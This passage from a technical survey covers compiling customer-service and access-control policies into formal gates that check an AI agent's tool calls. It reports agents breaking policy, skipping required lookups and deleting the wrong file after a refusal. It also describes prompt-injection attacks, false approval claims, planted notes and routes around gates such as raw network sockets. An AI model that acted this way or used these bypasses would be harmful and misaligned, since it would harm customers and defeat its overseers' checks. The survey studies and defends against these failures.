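| GPT-4o, all pieces at once | 36 | 29 | 81% | 56% |
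| GPT-4o, fine-tuned (best run) | 45 | 36 | 80% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 names, GPT-4o writes | 44 | 29 | 66% | 56% |

An older pipeline built on hand-written parsing rules had reached 59% and 67%, but its evaluation was based on only 36 expert rules for the same text, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The models marked every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly, and their mistakes were often in the conditions. Of o3's 57 rules, 44 had a conclusion that matched an expert rule, but only 36 of those also had the right conditions.

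The count is somewhat unfair to the models. Under the code, a supplier must explain how it prioritises complaints if a consumer is unhappy with the timeframe or asks for urgent treatment. The experts had formalized only the first case, so a model that included both lost points for the second. The count is also lenient in one respect. The models were not asked for the superiority relation because the text rarely needed it, but the rules on closing a complaint do need one, as did those on the cancelled flight.

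### Compiling a policy into a gate

NOMOS, the compiler that turned the airline's sentence about basic economy into a rule, gives the language model much less freedom. Yu and colleagues use the model in only one of the four passes, to propose rules. Programs split the policy, check the proposals, write out the accepted rules, and log every rejection and repair. The model was Gemma 4 26B, an open model that the company ran on its own hardware.

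A person writes the fixed vocabulary once for each domain, for a total of 34 predicates across the three customer-service domains. Each predicate comes with code that evaluates it, a list of the tools that can change its value, and the arguments it reads. The model can only complete the phrase "block when" with a condition from this vocabulary and name the tools concerned. A fixed table then determines whether the result is a prohibition or a precondition, because an earlier version that let the model write freely produced reversed rules, which blocked the cases the policy permits. The vote over five runs then decides on each combination of rule type, predicate and tool.

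For the basic economy sentence, the model completed the phrase with cabin_is_basic_economy, and the table made this a prohibition. One of the program's checks confirmed that no tool can lift the condition, so the rule couldn't block an action that would lift it. Other sentences need more rewriting. For example, the policy lists four grounds on which a customer may cancel, and the compiler turned this permission into a prohibition on cancelling when none of the four holds.

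The model made 79 proposals for the airline and 53 for an online shop in the same benchmark. Many could never have worked as written:

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers every tool and the program cannot narrow it down | 11 | 2 |
| The predicate reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the domain can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule demands the customer's confirmation for merely reading data | 5 | 0 |
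| The rule blocks the very tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

None of the proposals referred to a tool that doesn't exist, so a check for invented tool names would have found nothing. Repairing some proposals, rejecting others and merging duplicates left ten airline rules and five retail rules.

The last defect in the table came from a sensible instruction in the retail policy to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation, by email address or by name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool until the customer is authenticated. Two of the blocked tools look up a customer by email or by name and postcode, and they are the only way to authenticate anyone, so no conversation could have got past its first step. The program found the overlap by comparing two lists of tool names, removed the lookup tools from the rule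 and kept the rest.

To test the checks, Yu and colleagues compiled a fresh set of proposals with all checks switched off. Eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not function. The checks were still needed with a larger commercial model. Among its 91 airline proposals, six read an argument that the tool lacks, and one finished rule would have refused every call until the customer had authenticated, although the domain has no authentication tool. The checks look at one rule at a time, so they miss cases where two rules each block the tool the other needs, which leaves the agent stuck.

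### Replaying past behaviour

The structural checks establish that a rule can work, but not that it is correct. While developing NOMOS on a third domain, telecoms, Yu and colleagues compiled an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The resulting rule passed every structural check, but it prohibited payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one.

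Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying recorded conversations in which the agent had completed its task without a gate, and checking which calls the new rules would have refused. The reversed rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same predicate also guarded the tool that reactivates a phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls, so they could repair the rule for payment requests and keep it unchanged for reactivation.

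Replay takes almost no extra work, since the recordings already exist and the gate always gives the same answer. But it covers only what the agent did. It could not check the airline's rule for sending compensation certificates, because no successful run had used that tool. The threshold for raising an alarm, 90% of calls refused, is also a judgement made after the fact. Yu and colleagues chose it over 100% because the one bad rule they knew of had refused 47 of 49 calls. The check raised no alarm on the airline and retail rules, although one airline rule would have refused five of six bookings. Most refusals of this kind came from a strict reading of the policy, in which each change to the database needs its own "yes" from the customer.

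### What the compiled rules did to violations

Yu and colleagues then ran the agent with and without the gate, 250 times in each condition on the airline's tasks and 456 times on the shop's. To avoid evaluating the rules against themselves, they wrote a separate set by hand, with 16 rules for the airline and 11 for the shop, and checked every change the agent made to the database against it.

| | Without the gate | With the gate |
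|---|---|---|
| Airline: changes that broke a rule | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retail: changes that broke a rule | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

In the airline tasks, the agent made only a third as many changes with the gate as without it, because the gate refused 226 attempts. The refusals did not measurably reduce the share of runs that ended with the correct result. That share went from 39% to 48% in the airline tasks and from 52% to 50% in retail, and each difference on its own is within the margin of error.

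The violation rates without the gate depend on how one reads the policy. If a single "yes" may cover several announced changes, the rate falls from 36.8% without the gate to 2.6% with it for the airline, and from 13.6% to 5.3% for retail. These drops are smaller than under the stricter reading, but still large.

Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 occurred because the compiler never produced rules for the two clauses they broke. It proposed rules from only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retail policy's twelve. Violations of a clause go uncounted if the hand-written set omits it too.

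Hand-written rules used to check compiled ones can contain the same mistake. The compiled rule that wrongly blocks cabin upgrades and its hand-written counterpart apply the same predicate to the same tool, so they refuse the same upgrades. When Yu and colleagues applied both sets of rules to the recorded airline runs, all 228 refusals by the compiled rules matched the hand-written ones. The error emerged only when another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged a sample of refusals against the full policy. All 15 of the compiled upgrade rule's refusals in that sample concerned attempts to change only the cabin. In a separate audit, however, the judge got the facts wrong in 30 of its 77 disagreements with the hand-written rules.

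### Translating back and comparing

If nobody has an answer key, one can translate the formal rule back into English and see whether the meaning survived. Amrollahi and colleagues automated this for 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2:

1. A model translates the written rule into a formula.
2. In a separate call, without access to the original, a model translates the formula into English.
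3. A third call translates that English into a second formula.
4. An SMT solver checks whether any situation could make one formula true and the other false.

If such a situation exists, at least one of the three translations changed the meaning. A model then looks for the earliest step that went wrong, and another call repairs only that step. This repeats for up to three rounds.

On the first attempt, the two formulas agreed for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. When Claude performed every step, repair raised agreement to 85% for traffic and 86% for wildlife. GPT-5.2 attributed nearly every failure to the first translation, so it kept redoing the whole chain. When Claude diagnosed the errors and GPT-5.2 did the rest, agreement reached 91% for traffic and 95% for wildlife.

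The method misses errors that appear in both formulas. Suppose the first translation drops the exception for cancelled flights from the invented airline rule. The back-translation into English then bans changes without exception, the second formula does the same, and the solver finds the two formulas equivalent. Repair may make this worse, because its goal is agreement, which two formulas can reach by being wrong in the same way. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore had a small separate model compare each original rule with its back-translation. It judged the two unrelated or contradictory for about 16% of the rules whose formulas agreed and 29% of those whose formulas didn't. The model is error-prone on legal text, so these figures are rough, but agreement seems to be useful evidence, not proof, of a correct translation.

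Exceptions were among the hardest cases. When a rule suspended an obligation under some condition, the English version tended to state the exception as a positive rule, and the next translation reversed its meaning. The models also dropped thresholds that depended on another quantity, much as GPT-4o did with the hormone tests.

A shorter method compares the back-translation with the source. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, translated 714 sentences about who may access which data. A model filled in a fixed template for each sentence, and a compiler built the policy. Each rule was then translated back into English, and a separate model call judged whether the source sentence supported it. The check sent 10.5% of the sentences to a person, including 26 of the 31 with errors. An earlier system by the same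 group had tested only whether the policy was well formed. When the group planted errors of meaning in correct policies, such as access to a patient's whole record where the sentence allows only the medical identifier, those tests caught 9.2% of them.

Checking whether the text supports each rule catches additions and distortions, but it misses rules the model left out, because they have no back-translation to compare. Habib and colleagues added five fixed checks for some of these cases. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), which concerns statements about program code, compares clauses in both directions, so it counts omissions as well as additions. It also warns that round-trip translation is not always a reliable sign that the first translation was correct.

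### Translating several times

Voting over several translations, as in NOMOS, removes occasional errors but not mistakes that the model makes consistently. Yu and colleagues' smaller model attached the airline's insurance clause to the flight-change tool in five proposals, and the commercial model attached it to the baggage tool in five. Neither tool takes the argument that the predicate reads. A repeated error like this can win a vote, and here only the structural check kept it out.

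*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) compares candidate formalizations instead of counting them. In its example, the rule is that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated. One candidate requires an encrypted connection in which both sides identify themselves, plus a signed token that authorizes payments. A second requires only the connection, and a third accepts any valid credentials. A solver can order these from strictest to loosest, because any request that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, and any that satisfies the second also satisfies the third.

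The method starts from the strictest candidate norm that guarantees the requirement and moves towards more permissive ones. At each step, a language model judges only whether the extra cases the next candidate would allow still meet the written requirement. The search stops at the first "no". For a service that handles card payments under an industry standard requiring proof of payment authorization, only the first candidate demands that proof, so the search stops there and keeps that candidate.

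The resulting formula is sufficient, meaning that the written requirement admits everything the formula admits. A gate that must never let a violation through needs this property. If the model wrongly answers "no", the rule only becomes stricter than necessary, but a wrong "yes" can admit a violation. Acar and Goldweber, of Amazon Web Services, had experts judge 20 cases about cloud security. Their method chose a safe formula in all 20, while the most common translation was unsafe in five. Asking the same model about each candidate separately, without the ordering, was unsafe in another five and rejected every candidate in six. In a larger set of 152 statements, they confirmed three unsafe choices, but there may be more because they inspected only the cases that a model had flagged.

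A rule that is safe in this sense can still wrongly refuse a customer. The rule that blocks every change to a basic economy booking guarantees compliance with the sentence it came from, but it also blocks upgrades, which the airline allows.

### Testing decisions

One can also check formal rules by their decisions, regardless of their wording. Each test pairs a concrete request with the expected answer, allow or deny. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to 228 software projects on GitHub that use one of three access-control languages. OpenFGA determines access from relationships, such as a user owning a document. Cedar has rules about who may do what to which resource, with a list of the types and attributes that exist. Rego consists of logical rules over structured data.

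Reparo's task differs slightly from translating a policy document because the rules were scattered across program code, comments and documentation. In one online bookshop, the documentation lets publishers view their own books, the code defines which books count as their own, and a comment grants one publisher access to another's book. One model wrote a policy from this material, then corrected any errors found by the policy language's official checking tool. A model from a different company wrote the tests from the same material.

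| Language | Policies valid in form after repair | Agreement with the tests | Tests with six or more conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 100% | 98.2–99.6% | under 3% |
| Cedar | 99.1–100% | 82.0–86.5% | 36.6% |
| Rego | 99.0–100% | 76.3–80.2% | 35.8% |

Almost every policy was valid in form, whereas between 41% and 56% of the policies written by the projects' own developers failed the official tools' checks. However, about one in five decisions in Rego still differed from the expected one.

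Mostofa and colleagues attribute the differences between the languages to the number of conditions on which a decision depends. In OpenFGA, 82% of the tests involved at most one condition. Suppose a model gets each condition right 97% of the time, independently of the others. It would then get a decision that needs six correct conditions right only 83% of the time. Other factors probably matter too, since Cedar and Rego have about the same share of complicated tests. Rego has fewer very simple tests, and unlike Cedar it gives the model no fixed list of types and attributes.

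Some of the disagreement comes from incorrect tests. Two reviewers checked 390 tests and found 96.9% correct for OpenFGA, 93.1% for Cedar and 91.5% for Rego. The tests from a single model also covered only 51% to 78% of a policy's rules, relations or lines, depending on the language and the pair of models, so they can miss errors in the rest.

In a smaller experiment on 12 Cedar projects, a policy written from all the material agreed with 91.9% of the tests, while one written from the documentation alone agreed with 57.9%. Some gap was to be expected because the tests came from all the material, but its size suggests that the documentation omits much of what these applications require. A policy written from an airline's documents would similarly miss any unwritten practices its staff follow.

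Because the policy and the tests come from the same material, both models can also misread it in the same way. Reparo rechecks tests that conflict with the policy. In the bookshop, one test expected a refusal until a second reading turned up a code comment that grants the user access to the book. But when the policy and a test agree, nothing prompts a recheck, so a shared misreading stays in both.

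## Deciding whether a norm's conditions hold

A correctly translated norm can still produce a wrong verdict if it is applied to false facts. Suppose the gate correctly applies the rule against changing basic economy flights, but its data list Rossi's basic economy ticket as ordinary economy. The gate allows the change, and the audit record contains a valid derivation from the wrong cabin class. This is the grounding gap. No solver or prover can close it, because logic alone can't establish whether a ticket is basic economy. The size of the gap depends mostly on where the program gets its facts.

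### What a checker needs to see

Some predicates concern structured data. For example, the cabin class is a field in the reservation, so a program only has to compare it with a fixed value. Others concern the conversation, such as whether the customer has said yes to a change. Still others require judgment, such as whether a message offers compensation, which depends on what the message means.

*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) splits the airline's policy into 43 requirements and labels each by what a checker would have to see to verify it. By its labels, the arguments of the tool call are enough for 14 requirements, such as the limit of five passengers. Another 10 need the result of an earlier lookup, 15 need the conversation, and 4 need both. A guard that sees only the proposed call can therefore check about a third of the policy. That share looks too high, since it includes the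 ban on compensation for any reason the policy doesn't list, and the call that issues a certificate has no argument for the reason.

More computation can't make up for the missing information, and Kang and colleagues prove this. Let A be the proposed call, H everything that happened before it, and p(H, A) the probability that the call complies with the policy, given both. A guard that sees only A has to give the call the same score whatever happened before. Its smallest possible mean squared error is:

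`E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]`

The first term remains even for a guard with all the information, while the second is the error added by not having the history. Suppose customers have confirmed half of a set of identical booking calls. With the history, p is 1 or 0 for each call and the error is zero. Without it, the best score for every call is 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25 and is no better than chance.

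Even "the customer confirmed" contains more than one condition. The airline wants the agent to list the details of the change and then get a yes. The hand-written rules that Yu and colleagues used to measure violations check only for the yes, because a program can't easily tell whether a message lists the details. When they compared the rules' results with a language model's verdicts, 19 disagreements came from the missing check for details. Another 24 were about whether one yes covers several announced changes.

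### The agent's own word

NOMOS resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads, because it never counts the agent's own claims as facts. Such text may persuade the agent that the customer has approved a transfer, but the agent's saying so does not establish the approval. Each confirmation also covers only one attempt at a change. In one run, the customer confirmed a booking, the call failed on a formatting error, and the agent immediately tried the same booking again. The gate refused the second attempt because the customer had not confirmed again, and the agent passed the customer to a human.

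This caution blocks legitimate actions when the facts they depend on come from a document. Yu and colleagues also tested NOMOS on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which attackers plant instructions in the files and messages an agent reads. Their policy for the bank allows payments only to recipients whom the account holder has named or who appear in the transaction history. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in bill-december-2023.txt. The account number appears only in that file, so the gate refuses a legitimate payment. The policy can't distinguish this payment from one to an attacker's account in the same file, so the gate would refuse both.

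When there was no attack, the gate lowered the share of completed banking tasks from 79% to 71%, a difference within the margin of error. In a simulated Slack workspace, it lowered the share from 90% to 14%, because the agent's ordinary work there is to write to people and open links it finds by reading. The gate also cut the success rate of attacks in that workspace from 70% to zero. So the rule suits tasks in which the user names the target, but an assistant that has to act on what it reads becomes nearly useless under it.

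Tool results and user messages can mislead a gate too. An attacker could send the account holder a small unsolicited payment, which would put the attacker in the transaction history and so make them an approved recipient. AgentDojo's attackers can't create transactions, so the experiments don't test this. Matching the user's words is also fragile. In one run, the user asked the agent to delete file 11, but the gate refused and the agent deleted file 1 instead. The gate allowed this because it counted the "1" in a numbered list in the user's request as a mention of the file. NOMOS looked for verbs such as "update" and "pay" to decide whether the user had asked for a change, and it refused a request to "add an event" because "add" wasn't among them. Kang and colleagues report that FORGE's published airline policy also relies on lists of keywords, which they call brittle because customers paraphrase.

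### Asking a model about single facts

A language model can handle the paraphrases. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy engine from Google that uses one for a small part of the checking. A model writes a policy for each task before the agent starts, using only the user's request and the tool documentation. Most conditions in the policy are ordinary code that checks a call against earlier tool results. For example, a payment must match the amount on an invoice the agent has read.

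When code can't check a condition, the policy can call a model to answer one yes-or-no question. If the user wants a summary of notes.md emailed to Alice, the question is whether the email summarises the file. The model gets only those two texts, not the rest of the agent's history, which leaves less room for planted instructions. The answer can only narrow what the policy allows, so even if a sentence in the notes makes the model answer wrongly, the agent can still send only one email, only to Alice, and only after reading the file.

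These questions can also block legitimate work. In one case, the model rejected a user's update to a "standing order" for rent because the bank's records stored it as a one-time payment. Code has a similar weakness, as when one policy required "London Luxury Hotel" but the database had "London Luxury". Overall, an agent under Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than an unguarded one, depending on the model.

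Tiffany and colleagues don't measure how often the model answers a question wrongly. In their security analysis, they assume that an attacker can make it answer yes every time. Of the AgentDojo attacks that could still succeed under this assumption, 82% depend on the meaning of a text, such as a message. The model's checks add 1.4 to 3.5 seconds to an average task, while each coded check takes less than a millisecond.

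In *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025), a model judges many more of the facts. The system guards agents that use websites. GPT-4o extracts rules from policy documents and rewrites them until every predicate describes something observable. When the agent acts, the guard retrieves the rules for that kind of action and plans how to find the value of each predicate. It can search the session so far, ask a small specialised model a yes-or-no question, or use a moderation service to detect harmful content. A program then checks each rule against the values.

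Because some of the extracted rules are inaccurate, a broken rule does not automatically block the action. Each rule has a learned weight θ, and the probability of a situation is proportional to e raised to the sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies. The guard allows an action if:

`P(action taken) − P(action not taken) ≥ ε`

The operator chooses ε and raises it where safety matters more. One wrong truth value therefore doesn't necessarily decide the outcome, but the same mechanism can let through a real violation of a low-weight rule.

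Chen and colleagues tested the guard on about 3,000 recorded sessions. It gave the right overall verdict in about 91% of them, wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe ones, and identified 90% of the violated rules. It did worst, at about 86%, on cases where the agent had made something up, because the facts needed to notice this are often in neither the policy nor the session.

One baseline gave GPT-4o the whole policy and asked for a verdict. It was right about three times in four but identified only 31.5% of the violated rules, so many of its correct verdicts had little to do with the rules actually broken. An audit record built from its explanations would be misleading. A second baseline had GPT-4o check the rules one at a time and flag the session as soon as one seemed broken. This found 69% to 75% of the violated rules but wrongly flagged 15% to 18% of the safe sessions. With about 27 questions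 per session, a false alarm rate of 0.7% per question would produce the 18% if the alarms were independent.

VeriGuard (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) shows that a proof about the rules does not establish the facts they are applied to. A model writes policy code and a contract, which states what must be true before the code runs and what the code then guarantees. The Nagini verifier proves that the code satisfies the contract, but a model still has to extract the code's arguments from the agent's data, which is mostly text. In an example from the policy-writing prompt, the text mentions "alex@example.com and Dona Jhonson", and the extracted list has two addresses. The second, dona@example.com, is not in the text. Proven code that bans mail to outside addresses would then be checking an address that the model had guessed.

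On a benchmark of web tasks that the rules forbid certain users from doing, VeriGuard caught 99% to 100% of the forbidden actions, and 91% to 95% of its refusals were correct. It made no mistakes on questions to hospital databases with access rules for each role. These rates reflect both errors in extracting the arguments and errors in the policy code.

### A model that reads the whole conversation

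Before each change to the database, PolicyGuard gives a verifier model the proposed call, the policy, a checklist for that tool and the conversation so far. The model marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes the call or blocks it with an explanation. It is instructed to trust values from tool results, not the user's claims, and to treat any required step that never happened as not met. This resembles NOMOS's rule about facts, except that PolicyGuard relies on a model to follow the instruction, which it can fail to do.

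Kang and colleagues tested how much the conversation matters by removing it from the verifier's input in a version without the checklist. On tasks that require a change, 26% of attempts succeeded when the verifier could read the conversation. None of 104 succeeded without it, because the verifier couldn't see that a customer had agreed. On tasks the agent should refuse, the version without the conversation did slightly better, 99% against 96%. Results on refusal tasks alone can therefore make a verifier with too little information look very safe.

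The full version, with GPT 5.4 as the verifier, blocked all 14 changes that the agent proposed in tasks the agent should have refused. Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the verifier blocked three of four, and Gemini 2.5 Pro blocked 18 of 19. These numbers are small, and the labels apply to whole tasks rather than individual calls. The verifiers also blocked between 37% and 58% of all proposed changes, nearly always in tasks that do require some change. Such a block is correct if the customer hasn't yet confirmed and wrong otherwise, but the totals don't separate correct blocks from wrong ones.

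False claims made the verifier slightly less reliable. Without them, the guarded agent refused all 24 forbidden requests in all four attempts. The number it refused every time fell to 21 when the user claimed that a supervisor had approved the request, and to 22 when the researchers planted a note in the tool results saying that the action was already approved. The unguarded agent refused 18 every time without false claims, 18 with the supervisor claim and 16 with the note.

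A model can read everything and still get simple facts wrong. In Yu and colleagues' audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 30 factual errors in 159 verdicts. For example, it ruled that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline, and it refused cabin changes because some flights might already have departed, although all of them were in the future. The sample deliberately included many violations, so these figures don't give a general error rate. Ordinary code makes none of these mistakes, which is a good reason to use it instead of a model for any predicate that a program can look up.

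### How errors combine

Rules often have several conditions, so small error rates add up. As in the earlier translation example, a model that judges each of six conditions correctly 97% of the time gets all six right only 83% of the time (0.97⁶). Whether a misjudged condition changes the verdict depends on how the rule combines the conditions.

Suppose a booking is allowed only if six conditions all hold. If they do, a single mistake by the model wrongly blocks the booking. If exactly one condition fails, the gate wrongly allows the booking only when the model misjudges that condition and gets the other five right. Under the airline's cancellation rule, a customer may cancel if any one of four grounds applies: the booking is less than 24 hours old, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or insurance covers the reason. If none applies, a single mistake is enough to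 wrongly allow the cancellation.

| Rule | Actual situation | Wrong verdict | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six conditions must hold | all six hold | refusal | 1 − 0.97⁶ = 17% |
| All six conditions must hold | exactly one fails | permission | 0.03 × 0.97⁵ = 2.6% |
| Any of four grounds is enough | none applies | permission | 1 − 0.97⁴ = 11.5% |
| Any of four grounds is enough | exactly one applies | refusal | 0.03 × 0.97³ = 2.7% |

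The database shows whether each of the first three grounds for cancelling holds. If a program checks those and the model judges only whether insurance covers the reason, the 11.5% falls to 3%.

Errors probably aren't independent. One misread message can make several predicates wrong at once, in which case fewer calls go wrong than if the errors were independent. Asking the model several times and comparing the answers removes only occasional errors, as it does in translating text into logic, where an Amazon service uses this method. It also can't help when a term's meaning is unsettled, for example if nobody has decided whether jet lag counts as a health reason.

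### Triggers and exceptions

The same kind of mistake can harm either the airline or the passenger, depending on the predicate's role in the rule. For example, if the ban on changing basic economy flights had an exception for flights the airline has cancelled, "basic economy" would trigger the ban and "cancelled by the airline" would lift it.

| Predicate | Mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic economy (trigger) | judged false although true | a forbidden change goes through |
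| Basic economy (trigger) | judged true although false | a permitted change fails |
| Cancelled by the airline (exception) | judged false although true | a passenger loses a change she is entitled to |
| Cancelled by the airline (exception) | judged true although false | a forbidden change goes through |

To make a gate err on the side of refusal, a developer therefore has to have the model answer "yes" about triggers and "no" about exceptions when in doubt. Telling it to answer "no" to both would make the gate strict about exceptions but lenient about triggers. Whoever writes the question needs to know whether it concerns a trigger or an exception.

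Refusing isn't always safer. Miculicich and colleagues argue that for security, catching every violation matters more than avoiding false alarms, which is reasonable when a missed violation could leak data. But an airline that wrongly refuses a passenger whose flight it cancelled has also broken its own policy.

### When nobody has looked

A predicate can be true, false or unknown. When it is unknown, NOMOS blocks the call if the norm is a precondition and allows it if the norm is a prohibition. Because prohibitions allow such calls, an agent that never looked up Rossi's reservation could change his flights.

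Agents skip such lookups fairly often. Kang and colleagues examined the changes that agents made in airline tasks requiring a lookup. Unguarded, GPT 5.4 had skipped a required lookup before 34% of its changes, Gemini 2.5 Pro before 19% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before 15%. Many of these changes may have been correct anyway, but a prohibition that depended on the missing fact could not have stopped the incorrect ones. With PolicyGuard, the shares fell to 29%, 16% and 4%.

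One remedy is to add a precondition that the agent must have looked up the reservation, as Yu and colleagues' hand-written rules for the airline do. Another is to restate the prohibition so that the agent may change flights only if it knows the cabin and the cabin isn't basic economy. An unknown cabin then blocks the call, and the error message can list what the agent needs to look up. This adds one step when the answer is in the database. When only the customer knows the answer, such as the reason for a cancellation, the agent has to ask.

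A fact can also go missing because a predicate reads the wrong argument. For the simulated workplaces, the compiler attached a prohibition on unknown recipients to the tool for sending email. The predicate read an argument called "recipient", but the tool calls it "recipients", so the predicate was always false and the rule never blocked anything. In one workplace, five of the six links between a rule and a tool had this defect, and attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time, about as often as with no gate (7.3%). Yu and colleagues then added a check that finds such mismatches before the rules go into use. Without it, the audit record would have shown no refusals, just as it would if nobody had tried to break the rule.

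### Objects and pictures

A robot in a kitchen has no database to consult, and it may need a norm to establish the facts. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab et al., 2026) gives the example of someone asking "Can you pass me a mug?" in a room with one clean mug and two dirty ones. If the speaker wants a drink, the request means the clean mug, because people don't serve drinks in dirty ones. If the speaker is tidying up after an event, it probably means a dirty one. A program therefore can't work out which object the speaker means before it applies the norms.

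Abrams and colleagues described 120 such scenes in words and asked 210 people which object the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object that fits the norm won or tied for the most votes. Even in these, the share of answers naming only that object varied by norm, from 65% for the norm against cleaning things someone is still using to 31% for a library scene in which the robot should remove dirty items from the floor before dealing with the books. Many other people chose the expected object and at least one more.

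The researchers generated 9,000 variations of the 51 scenes and tested language models on them. Even the strongest models were inconsistent, sometimes between nearly identical scenes. Where people are this divided, a model that picks another object hasn't necessarily made a mistake, though it should at least pick the same one each time. The task was easier than a robot's because the descriptions already stated which mugs were dirty.

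Pictures add errors of perception. Chowdhury and colleagues tested norm reasoning on written stories and on comic strips that GPT-4o drew from them, some of which the researchers had to edit by hand. For the stories about knocking, an outside rater agreed with the answer key on every question about the text and on 96% of those about the pictures, so some of the models' difficulty with images may come from the drawings. On the written stories, the models were best at naming the norm and the person it applies to. In some versions of the stories, they did badly on whether anyone had scolded the violator and on whether anyone had punished the bystanders who let the violation pass. A system that relies on sanctioning would need to know both.

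## Checking each action before it runs

As with Rossi's request, a gate checks each tool call the agent proposes, and if it refuses one, it returns the reason to the agent. It then checks whatever the agent tries next. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), the gates can read the current database but can't change it or call a language model.

A gate also has to record calls at the right time. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) records an approved call before the tool runs. If only one refund is permitted and the connection drops, so that nobody knows whether it went out, the recorded call still counts as that refund and the agent can't send a second.

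Some gates have more responses than allow and block. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give every rule a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. In their example, a user asks an agent to send 100 dollars to Bob. This Bob is the user's son, but the agent might later pick a colleague with the same name, so the rule covers transfers to anyone outside the family:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
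trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the rule applies, the agent must ask the user before the transfer goes ahead. A rule can also stop the agent, run a substitute action or make the model re-examine its plan. In tests with agents that write and run code, such rules prevented over 90% of unsafe executions and added only milliseconds of delay.

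### Closing the other routes

A gate on the email tool achieves little if the agent can also run a script that sends mail. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate called FORGE, whose guarantee depends on two conditions. The gate must intercept every relevant action before it takes effect, which security researchers call complete mediation, and the facts supplied to the gate must be accurate. FORGE wraps the functions that several agent frameworks use to run their tools. It also wraps two common Python libraries for web requests, because a tool's own code may use them directly. An agent that wrote to a raw network socket would still bypass FORGE.

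Command lines are harder to check in advance, because the text of a command doesn't show what a script inside it will do. LeanGuard refuses any call whose effect it can't determine. In one set of experiments this led to 5,792 refusals, almost half of them for general shell commands. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first runs the command in a disposable layer over the file system, tracing its requests to the operating system and holding back its network traffic. The system then checks what the command did against the rules. If the rules allow it, the system applies the changes to the real file system and sends the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

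### What history adds

Some norms concern only the proposed call, while others depend on what happened before it. Three examples show the difference:

| Norm | What the gate must see | Language that can express it |
|---|---|---|
| A booking has at most five passengers | the call's arguments | rules about single calls, as in AgentSpec |
| The agent must authenticate the customer first | the call and a record of earlier events | temporal logic (LeanGuard) or Datalog over the history (FORGE) |
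| Nothing from a customer file may go to an outside address | where the data in the call came from | recursive Datalog (FORGE) or labels that travel with the data (Tether) |

For the passenger limit, an AgentSpec rule needs a trigger, book_reservation, and a condition that counts the passengers.

Checking for earlier authentication requires a language that can refer to the past. LeanGuard has three operators that do this. ONCE is true if a matching event occurred earlier, PREVIOUS if a condition held at the preceding relevant event, and SINCE if a condition has held without interruption from some earlier event until now. Calls to the shop's other tools must then satisfy "ONCE authenticated". Each operator can be limited to a period of time or to events about the same customer or order, so that reading one order doesn't count as having read another. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence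 an LLM Agent?* describes another gate, by Elkoussy and Perez, which uses first-order temporal logic (2026). The same specification is used to score finished runs and to block calls during a run.

FORGE expresses the same norm in Datalog. In simplified form:

`Deny(a) :- ToolCall(a), not AllowedBeforeLogin(a), not Authenticated().`

The second condition exempts customer lookup tools, the calculator, and transfers to a human. The NOMOS compiler had to add a similar exemption to its own rule, which would otherwise have blocked every conversation at the first step.

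For the customer file, the order of events is not enough, since data can pass through several messages and tools before it reaches an email. FORGE keeps a graph of events, in which each message, tool call and result points to the events that may have influenced it. A norm about origins can then follow the links. Adapted from an example by Palumbo and colleagues, the rules are:

```
FromFile(e) :- ReadsCustomerFile(e).
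FromFile(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), FromFile(f).
Deny(a)     :- ExternalSend(a), FromFile(a).
```

The second rule refers to itself, so it covers chains of dependencies of any length. If an email depends on a summary and the summary depends on the file, the rules block the email.

The graph is coarse, however, because FORGE assumes that each message a model writes depends on everything in the model's context. With a single agent, every email sent to an outside address after the agent reads a customer file therefore counts as coming from the file, whatever the email contains. The graph is more precise when several agents have separate contexts.

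Tether attaches labels to files instead. In an example by Sistla and colleagues, the agent uploads a harmless report to a website, copies a sensitive inventory over the report, and then repeats the upload command exactly. The gate allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the copy has passed the "sensitive" label to the report. The agent can still upload other files because it never read the inventory. As a precaution, Tether also passes the label on when a script reads one file and then writes another, even if the script copied nothing.

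### LeanGuard and what its proof covers

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs, which a small program checks. Sankar and colleagues used it to write policies for the benchmark's airline, online shop and telecoms company, with 45 rules for 43 tools. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. A permit places a call in an allowed class, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid blocks the call. For the permits P, requirements R and forbids F that apply to a call, the gate allows it exactly when:

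`(some p in P holds) and (every r in R holds) and (no f in F holds) and (no rule fails to evaluate)`

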